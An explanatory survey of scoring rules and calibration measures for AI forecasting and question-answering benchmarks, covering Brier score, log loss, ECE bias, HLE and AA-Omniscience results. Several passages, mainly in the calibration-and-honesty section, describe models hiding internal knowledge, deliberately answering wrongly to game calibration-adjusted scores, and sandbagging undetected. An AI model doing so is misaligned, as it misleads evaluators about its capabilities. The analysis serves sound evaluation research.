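With 10,000 questions, each rule has at least an 80% chance of declaring a statistically significant winner, and the winners are different models.

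When each model gives the same forecast every time, the ranking under each rule depends on whether the event's observed frequency is above or below a cutoff. The Brier score ranks A first if floods happen in fewer than 1.3% of years, halfway between the two forecasts. For log loss, the cutoff is 0.75%. The two rules rank different models first when the observed frequency is between 0.75% and 1.3%. Because the true probability is inside that range, the chance of this happening rises with sample size, from 37% with 100 questions to 57% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

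### Luck in forecasting tournaments

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers how often a worse forecaster outscores a better one by luck. He compares a "savant" who knows the true probability of every event with a rival whose forecasts are always off by 0.1. If the events are like coin tosses, the savant's expected lead per question is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rival then has about a 16% chance of beating the savant over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

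Nobody knows the true probability q of each event in a real tournament, but 4q(1 − q) is never more than 1. The standard error of the difference between two average Brier scores is therefore at most δ/√n, where n is the number of questions and δ is the root mean square difference between the two sets of forecasts. This limit depends only on the forecasts. If δ is 0.1 over 100 questions, the limit is 0.01, and MacKay would want a gap of more than 0.02 before concluding that one forecaster is better.

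MacKay won a forecasting tournament that the mathematics department at the University of York held for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002, but he estimates that a winner needs a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. The runner-up simply submitted probabilities based on bookmakers' odds. MacKay thinks the results could place each of the top 15 to 20 players only to within about three to five places either way.

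Rewarding only first place also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. A player who is slightly behind near the end can gain by exaggerating, since an honest forecast is unlikely to change the order, while the leader can gain by being cautious. MacKay was leading with a few games to go, so he replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones. He argues that players should have to submit all their forecasts in advance.

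### Which score finds the better forecaster sooner

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, tested how quickly log loss, the Brier score and the ranked probability score identify a perfect forecaster. The ranked probability score is related to the Brier score but treats a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. In each simulation, one forecaster always gave the probabilities that generated the results and the other gave different ones. A score succeeded if it gave the perfect forecaster the better average.

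The first experiment used five pairs of forecasts from earlier research. Log loss did best or about equal best in all five, except with very few matches. In one pair, one forecast gave a home win a 100% chance, and the other gave a home win 90% and a draw 10%. A single draw gives the overconfident forecast an infinite log loss, so it ranks below the other however many matches follow. Under the Brier score, the overconfident forecast can still score better despite one draw if there are more than 20 matches.

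In the second experiment, Wheatcroft turned bookmakers' odds on more than 30,000 English matches into probabilities. The imperfect forecaster used probabilities from a different match with similar odds. Log loss generally identified the perfect forecaster significantly more often than the other two scores. The Brier score beat the ranked probability score only when the two forecasters were very similar.

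The difference between two forecasters' total log losses is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the whole series of results divided by the probability the other gave. If one forecaster is exactly right and each is equally likely to be that one, choosing the forecaster with the lower total log loss picks the right one at least as often as any other method.

Log loss isn't always faster, however, if we know which kind of mistake the worse system makes. For two systems that repeat the same forecasts, the number of questions needed is

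n = 6.18 × q(1 − q) / (q − cutoff)²,

where the cutoff is the event frequency at which the rule switches from one system to the other. The next table compares a system that is exactly right with one that isn't.

| True probability | Other system's forecast | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 396 | 330 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 275 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 223 | 272 |
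| 0.9 | 0.7 | 56 | 75 |

Evaluators need fewer questions to detect an overconfident system with log loss than with the Brier score, and the reverse is true for an underconfident system. An evaluator concerned mainly with overconfidence therefore has a statistical reason to prefer log loss, apart from any reason based on how people will use the forecasts.

Wheatcroft acknowledges that a perfect forecaster is a theoretical construct and leaves the comparison of imperfect ones to future work. When neither system is right, log loss is no longer guaranteed to be efficient. For the flood models, it needs more questions than the Brier score, and the two rules favor different models.

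### Why small samples inflate calibration error

The average Brier score on a random sample of questions is unbiased however small the sample is, but ECE is not. Even a perfectly calibrated system will, by chance, have too many events in some bins and too few in others. ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system makes 200 forecasts, 20 at each of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. At 0.75, we expect 15 of the 20 events to happen, but the actual number typically differs by one or two, so chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between the forecast and the observed frequency. Averaged over the ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.07, although the true error is zero. With ten evenly filled bins like these, a perfectly calibrated system making n forecasts has an expected ECE of roughly 1/√n, or 0.03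 for 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 for 10,000. Using 20 bins for the 200 forecasts would raise the expected ECE from 0.07 to about 0.10.

This bias can reverse a ranking. If half the events happen, a system that always forecasts 0.53 has a true calibration error of 0.03. All its forecasts fall into one bin, so its expected ECE over 200 questions is 0.038, and it will usually score better than the perfectly calibrated system, whose expected ECE is 0.07. The perfectly calibrated system has the better expected score only with more than about 1,000 questions.

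Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias with more realistic forecasts. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, each time with 200 answers, 15 bins and confidences that resembled a real image classifier's. ECE was consistently large. The bias was worst for models with the smallest true errors, so it especially affects comparisons between well-calibrated systems. In another simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected.

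The bias is easier to correct for squared gaps. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, explain that chance adds an amount proportional to 1/n for each bin, so the total grows with the number of bins. They study a correction from meteorology that subtracts

o(1 − o) / (m − 1)

from each bin's squared gap, where o is the observed frequency and m is the number of forecasts in the bin. Suppose a system says 0.7 on 20 questions and 12 of the events happen. The gap is 0.10 and its square is 0.010. The correction is 0.6 × 0.4 / 19 = 0.0126, which leaves −0.0026. The gap is no larger than we'd expect from chance, so this bin provides no evidence of miscalibration.

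Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed for an accurate estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only to its square root with it. Using 100 bins instead of one therefore takes roughly 100 times as many questions without the correction and 10 times as many with it.

The correction can't detect errors that cancel out within a bin. After recalibrating an image classifier on ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with more bins they found that the true error was at least twice as large.

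Roelofs and colleagues propose using as many adaptive bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. They used this method to choose among three recalibration techniques for each of ten image classifiers. Its choice matched their best estimate of the right one for seven classifiers, compared with three for ordinary ECE. The corrected estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models, though, so neither method is best for every system.

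### Putting an interval on calibration error

A published ECE should come with a confidence interval, but one computed with the ordinary bootstrap can be misleading. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially for models with small errors. As the sample grows, chance error in the estimated squared calibration error shrinks faster for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one.

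Their own method allows for both cases. For yes-or-no forecasts it works as follows.

1. Sort the forecasts into bins of equal width.
2. In each bin, multiply the errors (outcome minus forecast) of every pair of different questions and average the products.
3. Average the results over the bins, weighting each bin by its size, and estimate the standard error.
4. Build an interval around this estimate, adjusting it so that it contains no negative values.
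5. Add zero to the interval if the estimate is small enough that a perfectly calibrated model could easily have produced it.
6. Take square roots to return to the original scale.

The second step removes the bias by multiplying errors from different questions, as rankECE does. In the bin with 20 forecasts of 0.7, it gives −0.0026, exactly the same as Kumar and colleagues' correction. *T-Cal* (2022) shows why the correction also matters for tests of calibration, using a constructed case in which only the corrected estimate reflects how miscalibrated a model is.

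An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, because there may be too few questions to detect miscalibration. The method also assumes that a model's calibration gap changes smoothly as its forecasts change, which nobody can fully check.

Chatterjee and Barber's test of perfect calibration doesn't need this assumption to avoid false alarms. It rejects perfect calibration if rankECE exceeds a limit calculated from the forecasts, but it has low sensitivity. For 1,000 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit in a 5% test is about 0.025, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 on every forecast. They also give a version for large samples.

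### Correlated questions and repeated answers

All the sample sizes so far assume that questions are independent, but benchmarks often include several questions about the same event. If a party does unexpectedly well in an election, for example, it may win many seats that a system predicted it would lose, so one mistake counts many times.

Suppose each event has m questions, and the paired differences within an event have an average correlation of r. The questions are then worth only

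n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Prophet Arena's 72,136 markets came from 1,367 events, or about 53 per event. If every event had the same number of markets, a correlation of 0.1 would make them worth about 11,700 independent markets, and a correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 2,700.

When questions are related, evaluators usually resample whole groups of them instead of single questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that combine an adjustment for these groups with paired differences, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does the resampling automatically. With either, the evaluator still has to choose the groups, for example by deciding whether questions about two countries' inflation rates belong together.

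Asking a model each question several times creates the same problem. Turtel and colleagues' five responses per question give 4,825 forecasts for each model but only 965 outcomes. Treating the forecasts as independent would make the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Such an evaluation would need roughly three to six times as many questions to achieve the precision it reports.

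Asking a model the same question several times reduces the noise from randomness in its responses, but this is often the smaller part of the total noise. Suppose the per-question difference between two models' Brier scores has a variance of 0.0225 apart from this randomness, both models score about 0.18, and each model's forecasts for the same question have a standard deviation of 0.05. With one response per question, the randomness adds about 0.0036 to the variance. Averaging the scores of five responses reduces the total variance, and therefore the number of questions needed, by only about 11%. Adding new questions is usually a better use of the budget, unless none are available.

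*AIA Forecaster* acknowledges that its bootstrap leaves out this randomness. A useful check, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is to run the same model twice and compare the runs as if they came from different systems. If the test often finds a significant difference, it underestimates the noise.

### Comparing many systems at once

Some differences between systems on a leaderboard will look significant by chance because there are so many pairs to compare. If Prophet Arena's 23 configurations were all equally good, testing all 253 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 13 false positives on average.

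*evalci* offers two corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If that p-value passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of claims that are false. The library applies either correction to every pair, so a user can't avoid it by reporting only the interesting comparisons.

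Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Li and colleagues made five comparisons and gave each its own 95% interval. Judging by its interval, the result that Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 has a p-value of about 0.03. Holm's method requires the second-smallest of five p-values to be at most 0.0125, so this difference would no longer be significant. The larger Qwen model's advantage over the smaller one would remain significant by a wide margin.

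The same issue arose in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which tested many prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions. Before any correction, six prompts seemed to improve forecasts significantly and one seemed to make them worse. The study's main analysis uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Correcting for many comparisons also raises the number of questions needed. To pass the first step of Holm's method for 253 pairs with 80% power, a gap of 0.02 would need about 1,170 questions instead of 348.

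Ranking systems by score can mislead even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose 20 equally good systems answer 1,000 independent questions, and the paired difference between any two has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. On average, the first-placed system will beat the last by about 0.012 in Brier score. Luck also inflates the score when a developer tests 20 versions of a system and submits the best one. Scoring the chosen version again on new questions removes this advantage, because the luck doesn't carry over.

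## Question-answering tests of confidence and honesty

In a question-answering test, unlike in a forecasting benchmark, each model forecasts whether its own answers are correct. Two models that take the same test therefore forecast different events, and a model that is nearly always right has the easier forecasting task.

A hypothetical model, X, gets 90% of its answers right and always states 80% confidence. A less knowledgeable model, Y, gets 60% right. It states 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and its accuracy in each group exactly matches its stated confidence.

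| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Log loss | 0.362 | 0.468 |

Y is perfectly calibrated, and users can tell from its confidence which answers to trust. X is underconfident, and its confidence doesn't help users find its mistakes, but it has the better Brier score and log loss because it knows more answers. These two scores are useful for deciding which model to ask, but not for deciding which model's stated confidence to rely on.

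One possible correction compares each model's Brier score with the score it would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. X scores 0.01 worse than this baseline and Y scores 0.09 better, so Y ranks first. But a model could exploit this correction by deliberately giving wrong answers. If X gave absurd answers to half the questions, with 0% confidence, it would beat its baseline by about 0.20.

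On *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. The paper calls Opus "best-calibrated" because of that score, which is the second of the three meanings described at the start. A human tester scored 0.105 with only 70.5% accuracy. Someone with the same accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208, so the tester must have been good at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

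### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, consists of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and used another model to check the answers. They then calculated a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same measure and writes out the formula:

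RMS calibration error = √(Σ (n/N) × (accuracy − mean confidence)²),

where the sum runs over bins of answers, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. This is the square root of a binned version of Murphy's calibration term.

In early 2025, the eight models that Phan and colleagues highlighted had accuracies of 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration errors of 73% to 89%. They interpret this combination as a sign of hallucination, or confidently making up answers. The models were certainly overconfident, but low accuracy also raises the calibration error. A model that reports 100% confidence every time has a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy, so it can reduce the error just by learning more answers.

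The next table includes that figure for comparison. The later results come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, and three of the model names come from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
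| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second-placed entry, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First-placed entry, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Gemini's error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but still close to what it would be if Gemini claimed certainty every time. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore comes from more accurate answers. The second-place entry has an error of 20 and is almost exactly as accurate as Gemini, so accuracy can't explain the difference between their errors.

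Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy. Ranking them by calibration error would give a very different order. OpenAI's o3 is 20th by accuracy, at 20.3%, but has the second-lowest calibration error, at 34.

In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated why o3 did so well. They replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and recalculated the error. They also ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of math problems that are easy for all the models.

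| Model | HLE: average confidence | HLE: calibration error | HLE: error with random confidence | GSM8K: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55% | 34 | 36 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 57 | 39 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 80 | 42 | 4 |
| o1 | 93% | 83 | 45 | 4 |

On HLE, a hard test, o3 has the lowest calibration error of the four models, but it isn't significantly better than random numbers. On GSM8K, an easy test, it has the highest error by the same measure, because it stated an average confidence of 84% while getting 97% of the problems right. It seems to have done well on HLE mainly because it stated lower confidence in general, which reduces calibration error when most answers are wrong.

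The published errors don't quite fit the formula. An RMS gap can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For o1, that difference is 85 points, but the published error is 83. The published errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also slightly too low. The code may leave out a few answers, but the discrepancies are too small to change the order of these models.

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models, like people, were overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A model's calibration error on a single test therefore depends partly on how hard the test is.

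The way the organizers chose HLE's questions makes this worse. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right, but the organizers keep only the 200 it got wrong, its calibration error on those 200 is 80 points. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because the organizers selected questions by their outcome. The effect should be strongest for the models used in the filtering and weaker for later ones, which gives newer models an advantage unrelated to how they state confidence.

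Wrong answer keys also increase the measured error. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as originally written, corrected another 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points in accuracy on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If an overconfident model's stated confidence stayed the same, its average overconfidence would shrink by as much as its accuracy rose. A model that answered every question correctly with 100% stated confidence would have a calibration error of about 20 points on a test where a fifth of the keys were wrong.

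These problems affect the size of the calibration error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object to using calibration error to measure hallucination at all, because a model that answered every question falsely with 0% confidence would have an error of zero. Many users would prefer no answer to a false one given with 0% confidence.

### Penalties for wrong answers

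Kalai and colleagues argue that models make things up partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so a model that admits ignorance scores lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

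Their remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the evaluator. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when q is greater than t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

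Suppose model A gets 70% of the questions right and 30% wrong, while model B gets 50% right and 10% wrong and abstains on the other 40%. Their scores per 100 questions are as follows.

| Penalty | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | −40 |

Model A gives 20 more right answers than model B and 20 more wrong ones. Those extra answers raise A's score only if a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right answer gains. With a penalty of 9, both models would score higher by abstaining on every question.

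Some widely used scores contain an unstated threshold. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. HLE's organizers took their method of asking models how confident they are from it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates and incorrect labels. They rank models by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.6, ahead of GPT-5.

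If a model attempts a share m of the questions and gets a share c of all the questions right, the F1 score simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + m).

One more attempt raises the F1 score if the chance of being right is greater than c/(1 + m), which is half the score. A model with a score of 55.6% gains by answering whenever it is more than about 28% sure. This threshold is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.38 for a wrong answer. Models A and B, which tie when the penalty is 1, have F1 scores of 70% and 62.5%. Because the threshold rises with the score, a weaker model can gain from guesses that are less likely to be right than a stronger model can.

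### The Omniscience index

The company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The instructions ask them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The Omniscience index is

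100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. We can use this rate and the accuracy to calculate the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, and then recalculate the first published results with other penalties.

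| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 0 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 16 | −6 | −50 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for first with no penalty. Claude Opus 4.1 leads with a penalty of 1, and it had the highest index of all 36 models tested. Among these four, Haiku ranks first once the penalty exceeds about 2.1, although it gives fewer than half as many correct answers as the others. These rankings come from rescoring answers the models had already given. If the instructions had announced a penalty of 3, the models might have abstained more often and ranked differently.

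Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would score 0 and rank fourth. They found that this hardly matters in practice, because the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate has a similar weakness, since it ignores how much a model knows and would be perfect for a model that never answered.

In an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, a different model led on each measure. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index (44), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%), and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%).

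In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. On v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both net score (formerly called the index), with 67, and accuracy, with 79%. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. For two Gemini 4 models, that share was only 4%.

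With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and lose its lead. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of only 20% would beat it, because that model would get about 3% of the questions wrong and score about −9. Fable's lead depends on assuming that a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good. That may be reasonable for someone who checks every answer, but not for someone who relies on the answers to choose a drug dose.

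### Calibration and honesty

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if its stated confidence matches its internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model can be either without being the other. For example, a model that internally estimates a 90% chance that its answer is right, and reports 90%, is honest but poorly calibrated if such answers are right only 60% of the time.

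The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose model Y still distinguishes internally between answers with a 90% chance of being right and answers with a 30% chance, but states 60% for all of them. Since it is right 60% of the time overall, it remains perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.24, so a proper score does reflect the lost information. But a model that really couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would get exactly the same scores, so neither measure can show whether a model is hiding what it knows.

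A proper score gives a system a reason to report its confidence honestly only if the system is trying to score well. If a model has learned to sound confident because people rated confident answers highly, for example, a proper score doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence matches its internal estimate. A system trying to look less capable than it is could give false answers with 0% confidence and still get a perfect Brier score, like the log-trained model in Damani and colleagues' prediction game.

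Training with a proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its confidence accurately, at least on questions like those in training. It doesn't guarantee that the model will do so elsewhere, such as in a conversation where the user hopes for a particular answer.

Testing for honesty requires evidence of the model's uncertainty other than the confidence it states. One method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The changing answers show that the model was uncertain, although it did not express uncertainty in any of them.

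Han and colleagues cite the original SimpleQA research, which found that confidence estimated by resampling was better calibrated than stated confidence. They didn't use resampling on HLE because it would have needed about 100 times as much computation. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that confidence inferred from models' behavior had a better Brier score than stated confidence.

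Agreement between repeated answers doesn't directly measure what a model represents. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. A method based on agreement can therefore count a consistent error as knowledge. Its results also depend on how much randomness the evaluator allows in the responses.

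Stated confidence can change with small differences in wording. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence on GSM8K, it gave no explanation, but its average confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Its accuracy barely changed. If o3 has a single internal estimate for each answer, at least one of the two prompts must have led it to report confidence levels that differed from that estimate. The change shows that o3's stated confidence doesn't simply report a fixed belief, but it isn't evidence of deception.

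*ConfidenceBench* reports that on questions designed to be unknowable, models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right far more often. Their answers apparently drew on information that their stated confidence did not reflect.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which these activations contained signals that predicted whether answers were correct. An evaluator could train a classifier on these signals and compare its predictions with the model's stated confidence. A large difference would show that the model contains information missing from its reports, but not that it was withholding that information, because the classifier may find patterns that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence.

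Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' published reports usually contain no calibration figures to compare with these alternatives.

### Proposals for scoring these tests

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, as some human exams do. They argue that no model can be best if the penalty is unstated, because the right level of caution depends on it. With a stated penalty, one model could in principle be best whatever the penalty is. Adding penalties to the main benchmarks should also influence developers more than another specialized hallucination test would.

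One objection is that such a test partly measures how well a model follows instructions about risk. Most users never state a penalty, and a model that is suitably cautious when told the penalty for a mistake may still guess freely otherwise. Evaluators could run the test with and without the stated penalty to measure the difference. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification. This division treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical error alike, and gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "sometime in autumn".

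Any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since the ideal one would depend on the user and the possible harm. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges this and suggests comparing accuracy and error rates at several confidence thresholds. It calls a model behaviorally calibrated if the model abstains when its chance of being right is below the stated threshold and answers otherwise. This tests how the model acts on its uncertainty without requiring it to state a percentage.

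Testing at several thresholds requires running the test several times, and results at the high thresholds are noisy. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and abstains on the rest. On 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of its score is about 1.8 points if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and 5.4 points if the penalty is 9. Measuring the second score as precisely as the first would take about nine times as many questions. Different models may also score best at different thresholds, but reporting that disagreement is better than hiding it by picking one threshold arbitrarily.

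If models state their confidence, an evaluator can cover every threshold in a single run. Rescale the scores so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and assume that a model answers whenever its stated confidence p is above t. Adding up its scores over all thresholds gives p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Averaged over the test, this is exactly half of

accuracy − Brier score.

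Damani and colleagues used the same combination as a training reward. Models X and Y would score 0.80 and 0.45, and a model that gave only absurd answers with 0% confidence would score 0, so a model can no longer get a good score by failing on purpose. But the combination gives even more weight to knowledge than the Brier score alone does, and it assumes that a model's decision to answer would follow its stated confidence. A model breaks that assumption if it states 40% confidence and still answers under a penalty of 3.

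Another approach is to publish a calibration error, a proper score and accuracy together. Scale Labs reports accuracy and calibration error for most models on its HLE leaderboard and describes calibration error as important. *ConfidenceBench* reports all three. With all three, a reader could see that X ranks first because it knows more and that Y is better calibrated.

Three figures don't produce a single ranking, so the people who run a leaderboard still have to choose one to sort by. All the figures based on confidence also depend on the prompt, as o3's results on GSM8K show, and none of them measures whether a model reports what it internally represents.

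*GRACE* (2025) proposes comparing models with people. Its questions reveal clues one at a time, and the score gives more weight to a model's confidence at clues where few people have answered correctly yet. Unlike HLE's calibration error, this partly accounts for difficulty. But the result depends on which people took the test. The score also rises in proportion to a model's confidence in a correct answer, so a model that is 60% sure would get its best expected score by claiming 100%. Absolute error is improper for the same reason.
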